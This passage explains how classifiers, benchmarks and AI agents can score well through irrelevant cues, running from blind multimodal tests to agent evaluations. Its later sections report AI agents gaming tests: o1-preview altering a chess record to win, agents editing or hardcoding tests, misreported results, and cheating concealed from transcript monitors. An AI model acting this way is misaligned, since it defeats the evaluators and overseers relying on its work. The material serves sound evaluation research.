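Sturm asks whether a network trained without the tempo confound would learn rhythmic patterns or "only appear so by use of another cue". He did not run the experiment, but computer vision researchers have found the worry justified.

Zhiheng Li and colleagues tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). They built a set of pictures in which a network had to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, both the background and a second object near the car usually matched the type of car. Several training methods designed to suppress one known cue reduced the networks' reliance on it but increased their reliance on the other. Li and colleagues also found that many networks trained on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, responded to a kind of watermark that earlier researchers had missed.

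Suppose that the background and the second object each reveal the type of car 95% of the time. If developers balance the backgrounds, the network can still get the right answer 95% of the time by using the object. Training rewards only correct answers, so it does little to make the network learn the shape of the car instead. A developer who retested only with new backgrounds would wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

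Overlapping confounds create the same risk in music. In GTZAN, the artist and the inaudible sound in a recording provide some of the same information. A system retrained on filtered recordings could still identify an artist by voice, and one trained on more artists could still use the sound of a particular studio. The four-way test of Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues would detect either substitution if the developers reran all of it after the repair.

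Much of this evidence concerns images in which researchers planted simple cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of methods for detecting and removing shortcuts, lists subjects that need more work, including more complex shortcuts, tasks other than classification, and data other than images. Nobody can say how often one cue replaces another in ordinary music software. A developer can find out whether this has happened in a particular system only by testing it again.

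### When retesting can stop

No series of tests can prove that a system is free of irrelevant cues. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues point out that a dataset may always contain confounds that nobody has thought of. The decision to stop is therefore a judgement about the use case, like the decision to accept a horse in the first place. A playlist generator needs less testing than a medical scanner. It is reasonable to stop when all of the following hold:

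- The developers have retrained the system since the last repair and repeated the tests for every suspected cue, not just the one they repaired.
- Removing the suspected cues, separately and together, changes the score by less than a limit that they set in advance.
- Changes that should matter still change the answers, so the system has not become insensitive to everything.
- The system does about as well on material from a source that does not share the known confounds.
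- A fresh search of the data and of the system's errors has turned up no new suspect.

The number of test items limits what the second condition can show. Suppose that developers filter 300 recordings in a way they chose beforehand, and the system gives the same answers as before. If filtering really changed 1% of answers, they would see no changes at all with a probability of

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. With only 30 recordings, the same result would rule out only rates above about 10%. And the conclusion applies to that kind of filter, on that kind of recording.

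After any further training, a repaired model may rely on the cue again. In the texture experiments of *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, later training on data with strong shortcuts could undo the benefit of having weakened the link between the cue and the answer earlier. A company that buys a repaired model and adapts it to its own recordings therefore has to repeat the tests on the adapted version. It also has to repeat them if it uses the unchanged model on recordings from a new source.

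## Testing language and multimodal benchmarks for the same fault

The systems discussed so far mostly choose from a short list of labels. A language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue any text it receives, can answer questions on almost any subject. Multimodal models can also take in pictures, sound or video. Researchers compare these models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark is a labelled dataset, so it can have the same faults as GTZAN.

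Pfungst removed the signal he suspected Hans was using to see whether the horse would fail. Researchers can do the reverse with a question about a picture by removing the picture, which the model should need, and checking whether the model still answers correctly. They don't have to guess in advance what the cue might be.

### Answering half a question

Researchers first used this check widely on text. In a task called natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, where always choosing the most common label would be right 34% of the time. The people who wrote the second sentences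 had left cues to the label in them. For example, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never" when writing a contradiction.

Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao (2019) found a similar cue in a test of argument comprehension, in which a model chooses which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. BERT, a leading language model at the time, got 77%. Guessing gets 50%, and untrained people got about 80%. But BERT could get 71% without being given the reason or the claim. One cue was the word "not", which appeared more often in the correct statement. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated, which made the other statement correct. Every word in the statements now occurred equally often in right and wrong answers, and BERT's best score fell to 53%.

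The same year, Tom McCoy and colleagues published a test named HANS, after the horse. It contains pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". These sentences share most of their words, but the first does not imply the second. BERT got about 84% on an ordinary inference test but wrongly judged that the implication held for most such pairs. These models are long out of date, but researchers still withhold part of the input and write questions on which relying on the cue leads to the wrong answer.

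### Music questions without the music

*MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 1,187 multiple-choice questions about 644 recordings. A language model wrote the questions from people's descriptions of the music, and 222 people checked them while listening. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of five audio models scored 51.4%.

That result is weaker evidence of progress than it looks because of how the options were designed. One wrong option is relevant to the question but false for the recording, another is true of the recording but doesn't answer the question, and the last is neither true nor relevant. A careful reader can often rule out the last two without hearing anything. Someone who always did this and then guessed between the remaining two would average 50%, and a lead of 1.4 points over that could be luck on a test of this size.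 The baseline should therefore be the score someone could get without the ability being tested, which may be much higher than one divided by the number of options.

Weck and colleagues suspected that the models relied mainly on the text, so they replaced each recording with noise or with another track. Three of the five models' scores did not drop significantly. Two of those three models had scored 32% or less in the main test, so their scores had little room to fall, but the third had scored 43%.

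In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to 11 language models that cannot process sound. The models often declined to answer because they could not hear the music, so the researchers told them to guess. Eight scored above 50%, and the best scored 56.4%. One audio model, OpenMU, scored lower than the text-only model its developers had built it from.

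One question was which instrument starts a piece: a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar or vocals. A text-only model ruled out the tune because it is not an instrument, reasoned that guitars often open folk, rock and pop songs, and correctly chose the guitar. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't show whether a model can recognize the sound of a guitar.

The researchers then kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong options. They measured how much each question depends on listening by

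PI = P(wrong options) / P(all options)

where P is the probability that a text-only model assigns to those options. If it gives the correct answer 60% and the three wrong ones 40% between them, PI is 0.4. The average was 0.427 for the original options. The researchers generated many plausible alternatives and kept those that the text-only model found most tempting, which raised the average to 0.861. That model now gave the correct answer a probability of only about 14%, less than if it had no preference.

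Its low score on the new version is partly due to this selection, just as a search for harmful filters can lower a good classifier's score. But the other text-only models, which were not used to choose the options, also fell to near chance. The four audio models stayed above chance with the real recordings and fell to chance or below when given noise. The new version therefore gives better evidence than the old one that these models used the sound.

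Replacing the wrong options could not fix the questions themselves. In two of them, the answer marked correct is that the description does not specify the matter, but the model never receives a description.

Developers of newer music tests run such controls from the start. *Music I Care About* (2026) describes a way to generate questions about almost any music, given as audio, an image of the score or symbolic notation. Withholding the music or replacing it with nonsense clearly lowered the scores, but they stayed above chance, which the paper treats as a reason to write better wrong answers. *MUB* (2026) discusses HumMusQA, a test with 320 questions written and validated by experts, as related work. Experts should write fewer absurd options, but they also know which answers are typical of a genre, so their questions still need to be tested without the sound.

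### Picture and video questions without the pictures

In video tests, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave seven leading models only the questions and answer options. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on all three tests:

| Test | Random choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro without the video | Share it could answer, if it guessed the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0% | 58.2% | 44% |
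| VideoMMMU | 9.8% | 61.1% | 57% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 63.4% | 54% |

The last column allows for luck. If a model can work out a share k of the answers from the text and guesses the rest, with chance c of being right, its score without the video is b = k + (1 − k)c, so

k = (b − c) / (1 − c)

Zhang and colleagues sort the questions that models can answer without seeing the video into four kinds. In the first, the wording gives the answer away, as when a cookie that somebody decorates "becomes more colorful". The second needs only general knowledge, such as that people descending a cliff rely on a rope. In the third, only one option is sensible, such as pouring oil into a wok rather than onto the floor. In the fourth, the model guesses what a typical video would show and happens to be right, as when it answers that a cat is grooming itself.

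To prevent this, VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Stronger models know more and are better at eliminating options, so they can answer some of the remaining questions without the video.

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on six picture and video benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. This ratio does not correct for guessing. On a four-option test, where guessing gets 25% on average, a model that scores 33% with the images and 25% without them keeps 76% of its accuracy. A model that scores 80% and 60% keeps 75%, but its score without the images is far above chance. Benchmark reports should therefore give both scores and the chance level, not only the ratio.

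Asadi and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment is easier to interpret. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions it had not trained on, it did better than every leading multimodal model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must predict the answers very well. The text model they started from came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions.

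A user also cannot detect the problem by reading a model's explanation. When models were asked about images they had not been given, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. These descriptions looked much like their descriptions of real images.

The instructions also affect the result. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. A researcher who only asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark the model can answer from text alone. It is safer to run the test both ways and use the higher score.

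### Where the blind score comes from

A model can do well on a multimodal benchmark without the images because the questions and answers contain patterns or because the model already knows the subject. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to distinguish these causes. Researchers train a text-only model on some of the benchmark's questions and answers, then test it on the rest. Learning the benchmark's patterns should raise the score, whereas knowledge from earlier training should already show in the score before this training.

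The training raised scores by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, both of which use questions that follow templates. It made little difference on MMMU, a test of university subjects, but GPT-4o could correctly answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the image, mostly from knowledge.

An ordinary blind test can miss this difference. The untrained model got 24.2% on MMStar, which its designers had restricted to questions that need the image, and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Both scores are at chance, but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. Like predicting GTZAN's labels from inaudible sound, this method shows what a system could learn from an irrelevant part of the data.

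Models can exploit some patterns with hardly any learning. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that one model scored 100% without the images on a multiple-choice volume task with a fixed layout, where random guessing would score 20%. On other tasks, models gave the same answer every time, which happened to be a common one. Without images, scores on three tasks barely changed while others fell by up to 60 points, so an average over all the tasks would have hidden both extremes.

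*SurgCheck* (2026) found a similar split in questions about photographs of operations. When asked to identify the surgeon's action, a model trained for this purpose scored 79.4 with the photograph and 72.6 without it. The photograph mattered much more when the model had to work out where things were or combine several facts.

Researchers can also withhold the question and keep the picture. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) uses this test in a Polish benchmark, along with one that withholds the picture, because earlier work had shown that models often pick the right answer from the options alone.

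Tests of whether a model knows when it cannot answer have the same weakness. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions about pictures. In one set, a classifier given only the text could separate the two kinds perfectly, because the designers had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using standard phrases. In another, a classifier given only the images could also separate them perfectly, because the masking left visible traces. On the paper's own test, both methods scored about chance.

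### What a blind test leaves open

A model with a high blind score can answer many questions without the picture, but it may still use the picture when it has one.

One way to test whether a model uses a picture is to swap it. If the question is what colour a car is, a researcher can replace the red car with a blue one and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The answer should change if the model uses the picture, but not if it relies on the wording. Weck and colleagues did part of this test with music by substituting random tracks, but they measured only whether accuracy fell. Substituting a track that makes another option correct would show whether the answer changes with the music.

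### Changing names, numbers, options and wording

In a text-only benchmark, withholding any part of a question may make it impossible to answer. Researchers can instead change features that should not affect the answer, as Sturm did with music.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) with GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. They turned 100 problems into templates and generated versions with different names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. The researchers also added irrelevant statements, which lowered scores by up to 65%. In a problem about how many kiwis somebody had picked, for example, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

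Those results describe models from 2024, and some of the changes may have made the problems harder. Changing a name doesn't make a sum harder, but using larger numbers can. Adding an irrelevant remark also tests whether a model can work out which facts to use, which is arguably part of the task. A lower score is clear evidence of a fault only if people find the new version as easy as the old one.

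The order of the options, in contrast, should never matter. Zhang and colleagues rotated the answer positions in the text-only questions they used to select training data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results stayed the same 97% of the time. A preference for a certain position therefore explains very little of its success without the video.

Results from rewording questions are harder to interpret. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested models on several versions of questions about the same pictures, and the models did worst on the version written directly from the image. The paper calls this only suggestive, because the new questions may be harder. It then kept the wording fixed and withheld the images. Several openly available models that had answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the picture answered only 5–9% correctly without it, so they clearly needed the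 images on this test.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines rewording with repetition. The test, published in November, has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related questions, all meant to be easy for people. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front are not steaming. The researchers wrote the original questions themselves and kept only those that at least one model in a small panel got wrong at least once in four tries.

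The five best of 18 models were right on 96–98% of single attempts. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and related questions, their scores fell to an average of 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%). For every group of questions, all five models could produce a correct answer at least once in four tries.

Occasional slips are enough to explain a fall of about this size. A model that errs at random on 3% of attempts has a chance of

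0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

of getting four in a row right. If its errors were all concentrated on a few groups of questions, the stricter score would stay close to 97%. These results therefore suggest unreliability rather than a hidden cue, although 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the slips are far from evenly spread. The errors are probably also more common than on a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers selected questions that had caused trouble.

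### Telling a cue from a memorised item or a slip

Language models train on much of the public internet, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. A model can therefore be right because it has memorised the item, which is a different fault from relying on a cue. In music classification, the nearest equivalent is an exact copy of a test recording in the training data. These checks help to separate the possible explanations:

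| Check | If the model uses a cue | If it memorised the item | If it has the ability but slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Same answer | Same answer | Answer varies |
| Withhold the picture or sound | Score stays above chance | Score stays above chance | Score falls to chance |
| Write new questions in the same way | Score holds | Score falls | Score holds |
| Write new questions without the cue | Score falls | Score falls | Score holds |

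Withholding the input doesn't show whether a model relies on a cue or has memorised the item, because it can also recall a memorised answer from the question alone. New questions written by the same method can separate the two, because they contain the same cue but their answers have not been published. Real models may combine cues, recall and the intended skill, so the results are rarely this clear.

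Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the third check on GSM8K by writing more than 1,000 new problems of similar difficulty. Some models' scores fell by several points on the new problems, while the strongest models' scores hardly fell. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which points to memorisation. But even the models whose scores fell still solved most of the new problems, so memorisation explained only part of their original scores.

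Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning the benchmark's name made models more accurate, which is a less direct sign of the fault. They attribute this to test items that leaked into the training data and to patterns learned from the public training questions, but their experiment does not separate the two.

Benchmark developers can limit memorisation by keeping questions secret or replacing them. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a test of expert knowledge that keeps some questions private to measure how far models have adapted to the public ones. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams. When models could use software tools, it gave zero to any attempt exposed to the answer key.

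Wrong reference answers provide another check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 properly would score about 84%. As with GTZAN, a higher score would be a reason to investigate, because the model may have seen the faulty answers or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions.

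### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Researchers found the faults above in benchmarks they chose to investigate. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic review of construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its developers' conclusions.

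| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Developers defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| They gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| They compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| They compared models with people | 32.4% |
| They used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of a disputed concept, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from easily obtained datasets. Bean and colleagues found at least one weakness in almost every paper.

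These figures are based on what developers reported, so they do not measure how many of the benchmarks a model could pass by using cues. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

The recommendations overlap with the steps in earlier sections: defining the ability, choosing representative questions, measuring unrelated skills separately, checking for memorised items and studying the errors. Bean and colleagues apply them to GSM8K and conclude that it is a generally valid test of school arithmetic problems, but that treating it as a test of logical reasoning would need more explanation. A GSM8K score therefore supports a conclusion about arithmetic better than one about reasoning. Sturm and Flexer likewise found that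 a BALLROOM score supports one conclusion better than another.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical way to check what benchmarks measure. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models and be less closely related to scores for other abilities. This check can reveal a benchmark that measures something different from the rest, but not a cue that all of them share. If models could answer every picture test from the text alone, their scores on those tests would still be closely related.

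### A flawed benchmark does not show that the ability is absent

If a model can score 60% on a benchmark without the pictures, the benchmark is poor evidence of whether the model can see. Blind scores alone therefore don't show that multimodal models cannot see, and finding out requires a better test.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, built a benchmark by filtering 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks. They tested five models on the questions without the images and removed the 40.7% that the models could usually answer. They then removed questions that nearly every model got right and those that experts judged defective, which left 7,262. Average scores fell by 20.3%, but the ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new rankings. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 66.8% across the seven kinds of skill in the filtered benchmark.

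So the original benchmarks exaggerated how well the models used pictures but still ranked the models in roughly the right order. This is reassuring for someone choosing between a weak model and a strong one. But the 27 models ranged from very small ones to the leading commercial systems of the time, and a high correlation over such a wide range could hide changes in rank among models with similar scores. Other shared faults, such as the inaudible sound in GTZAN, have changed rankings much more.

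The fall in scores also exaggerates the effect of the cues, because Yuan and colleagues removed easy questions as well as those answerable from text. A model may also have used the image for some questions that it could have answered without it. On the other hand, some failures came from defective questions, which made up 27.8% of the 695 original questions that twelve models all failed.

Strong models also do well on material that they cannot have memorised. The best models answered Kelly and colleagues' newly written questions correctly on at least 96% of single attempts. ARC-AGI-3 provides further evidence by placing models in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measuring how efficiently they learn to solve them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed about half as many actions per level as people did. The same model scored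 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software instead of OpenAI's own adapter. The lower score still shows substantial success in new environments, but the 37-point gap shows that scores depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

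## Judging agents that pass the check and miss the purpose

A classifier can only choose a label, so any cue it uses must already be in the data. An *agent* is a system, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs and searching the web. It can get a high score by doing something the people who set the task never wanted, sometimes by changing the test itself.

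Researchers use the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that satisfies the letter of a goal without achieving what its designers intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to race. The program learned to steer the boat in circles around a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the course, but it scored about 20% more than human players. When the goal is a training reward, people often call this behaviour *reward hacking*.

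### Systems that can represent the intention

The boat program is much like a horse such as the radio archive's hum detector. In both cases, people rewarded something that usually accompanies what they wanted, and the system learned to earn the reward without doing what they wanted. Neither system had any information about what people intended. The boat program received the screen image and a score, and neither indicated that the goal was to win a race.

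A language-model agent receives its task in words, and its training data contains much about what people usually mean by them. It may therefore be able to represent what the user intended even when it doesn't act on it. In February 2025, TIME reported an example from an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies how AI systems misbehave. The researchers told models to beat a chess program much stronger than any of them. In one losing game, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the recorded positions of the pieces, which made its opponent resign.

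A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acts. But this model did distinguish in writing between winning and winning fairly, which the boat program could not do.

An agent that games a test may still have the ability the test was meant to measure. Clever Hans failed without his cue because he could not add, but an agent that edits a failing test may be able to fix the program. Evaluators can find out by blocking the shortcut and running the task again. Instructions may also help with an agent, whereas a music classifier that relies on hum cannot follow them. An agent may also approach the task differently each time, so one run without the shortcut is weak evidence about the next.

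### A patch that passes every test

Suppose that the radio archive's website displays a track of 4 minutes and 5 seconds as "4:5", and the archive asks an agent to correct the format to "4:05". Three automatic tests check the agent's *patch*, its proposed change to the code. They require 245 seconds to appear as "4:05", 61 seconds as "1:01" and 600 seconds as "10:00". All four of these patches pass:

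| What the patch does | New test: 275 seconds gives "4:35" | New test: 187 seconds gives "3:07" |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a zero only when the seconds are below 10 | Pass | Pass |
| Always adds a zero after the colon | Fail ("4:035") | Pass |
| Returns stored answers for the three tested lengths | Pass | Fail ("3:7") |
| Gives correct answers, but duplicates code the website already has | Pass | Pass |

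The archive wrote its three tests from the bug report, so they all use track lengths with seconds below 10. If track lengths are evenly spread, the website originally got about one in six wrong. With the patch that always adds a zero, it passes every test but gets about five in six wrong.

Each new test exposes only one of the two faulty patches, so a tester who added just one test would accept the other patch. Someone also has to read the code to tell what kind of fault a test has exposed, because always adding a zero could be an honest mistake, while storing the expected answers is specification gaming. No test of the output can detect the duplicated code, which will cause trouble when somebody updates one copy and forgets the other.

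### Would the maintainers accept it?

In open-source software, maintainers decide which patches to merge into a project. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares maintainers' decisions with automatic tests. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

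The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best achievable score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

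Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, some because they broke other code, and some because they didn't solve the problem. An agent can make any of these mistakes without trying to game the tests.

The adjustment is only approximate. Suppose that a share g of a model's patches deserve merging, and that maintainers accept 68% of those but also a share b of the rest. The adjusted score is then

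(0.68g + b(1 − g)) / 0.68

which is higher than g unless b is zero. If g is 40% and b is 10%, for instance, the adjusted score is 49%, so the method flatters the model. The error could also go the other way. If maintainers recognised some of the human patches as ones their project had merged, the 68% is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, and better instructions might fix many style problems. The patches were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison of tests with human review. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically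 significant when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

### Grading whole jobs by hand

Much work has no automatic tests, so somebody has to write down what a good result looks like. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for tasks its employees do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI models' work against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

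Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back every one of those pieces of work. The score may also come from the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report with an error like this could meet most of the requirements and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

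In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable. Someone choosing between them by the index would have missed this difference.

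The universal failure is less informative than that difference because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The remaining tasks will therefore tend to show models failing, however much the models improve.

Results from human grading can also become outdated quickly. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a test in which 40 judges assessed agents' work on real freelance projects. They found that a reasonable client would accept only 2.5% of the best agent's work. About a year later, the best models did passable work on around a fifth of the projects, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

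A grader who looks only at the finished work can miss harm done along the way. ShellBench tests agents on everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and bills. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that about 10% of attempts with a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task with records about handing over a laptop, agents failed to recognise and hide a confidential access token in 18.6% of attempts.

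### What the cheating rates count

An agent that makes an honest mistake and one that exploits the test can get the same score. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) distinguish the two by making honest success impossible. In the archive's case, they would change the first test to require "4:06" for 245 seconds instead of "4:05", or keep that test and add a second one that contradicted it. They instruct the agent to follow the written request, leave the tests alone, and stop if the two conflict. An agent that passes must have disobeyed, for example by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises them.

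GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%. On puzzles with contradictory tests, its pass rate fell from 92% to 1% as the instructions became stricter. The loosest version told the agent both to follow the request and to pass all the tests, so "cheating" is a harsh word for a pass under that instruction, because nobody can do both.

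In another experiment, agents could stop and ask for a person to intervene. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and lowered the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly, so they were not giving up on everything. This is better evidence than the chess transcript that models can represent the intention, because an agent can't ask for help mainly on contradictory tasks unless it detects the contradiction.

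These rates apply only when no honest solution exists. Suppose an agent solves 80% of ordinary tasks honestly and games the tests on half of the rest. It would score 90%, and one in nine of its passes would be false. A better agent with the same tendency would produce fewer false passes, because it would need the shortcut less often.

Other tests can be completed honestly, and they count different things. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes reward hacking as exploiting loopholes to score well without genuinely completing a task. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a similar test called CheatBench. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that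 Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in hacking exercises. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers 13 models on multi-step tasks.

| Measure | What counts as cheating | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Exploiting a loophole instead of completing the task | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench | Shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
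| AI Security Institute | Prohibited actions and ways around the intended solution | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Skipping checks, inferring answers from nearby data or tampering with the scoring | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (a DeepSeek model) |

The institute uses "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. Rates from different rows are not comparable, since the tasks, the opportunities and most of the models differ. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, has a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios and 11% on CheatBench. Buyers can compare models within one row, but they have to test models on their own tasks and instructions to learn what rate to expect in their own use.

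Small rates can still matter. Gray Swan argues that the target should be very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent with a rate of 0.8% met 100 independent opportunities, the chance that it would exploit at least one is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

A low rate also doesn't mean that an agent does what its user wants. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's scenarios, but in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user asked for. This is one commentator's impression, but it is compatible with the low rate, because an agent can misjudge a request without exploiting any of a test's loopholes.

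### What each remedy costs

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. This may be because tests often contain details that the written request leaves out. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their scores on the original tasks. It also stopped them from passing by editing the tests, though they could still write code that recognised particular tests.

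Hidden tests don't help if they have the same gap as the visible ones. For example, three more track lengths with fewer than ten spare seconds would leave the gap in place. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that are easy to game and compared several ways of detecting gaming, using human review as a check. Hidden tests improved detection only minimally, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that a project's own tests often check for one specific change, so they may reject other valid solutions. This error was rare in METR's sample, where only 1 of 27 problems had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

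Human grading can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, but it requires people who know the work, and they disagree. The maintainers who graded patches for METR rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Graders can also reward the wrong thing. Mercor, which runs the APEX-Agents benchmark of professional tasks, found that models were raising their scores by hedging aggressively (Mercor, 2026). After it stopped rewarding noncommittal answers, the top model stayed first but other rankings changed. Replacing people with AI graders saves money, but in Epoch's November tests models preferred their own output to better human work.

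A reviewer can also read the record of an agent's actions, which may reveal cheating that the final result doesn't show. The records are long, so researchers usually have another language model read them. In ImpossibleBench, such monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Because monitors miss some cases, the AI Security Institute treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds. If its monitor caught half of the cases and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 28%, not the measured 14.1%.

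Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute. In the institute's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Training against a monitor could make the problem worse. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models may inadvertently learn in training to hide their cheating from monitors.

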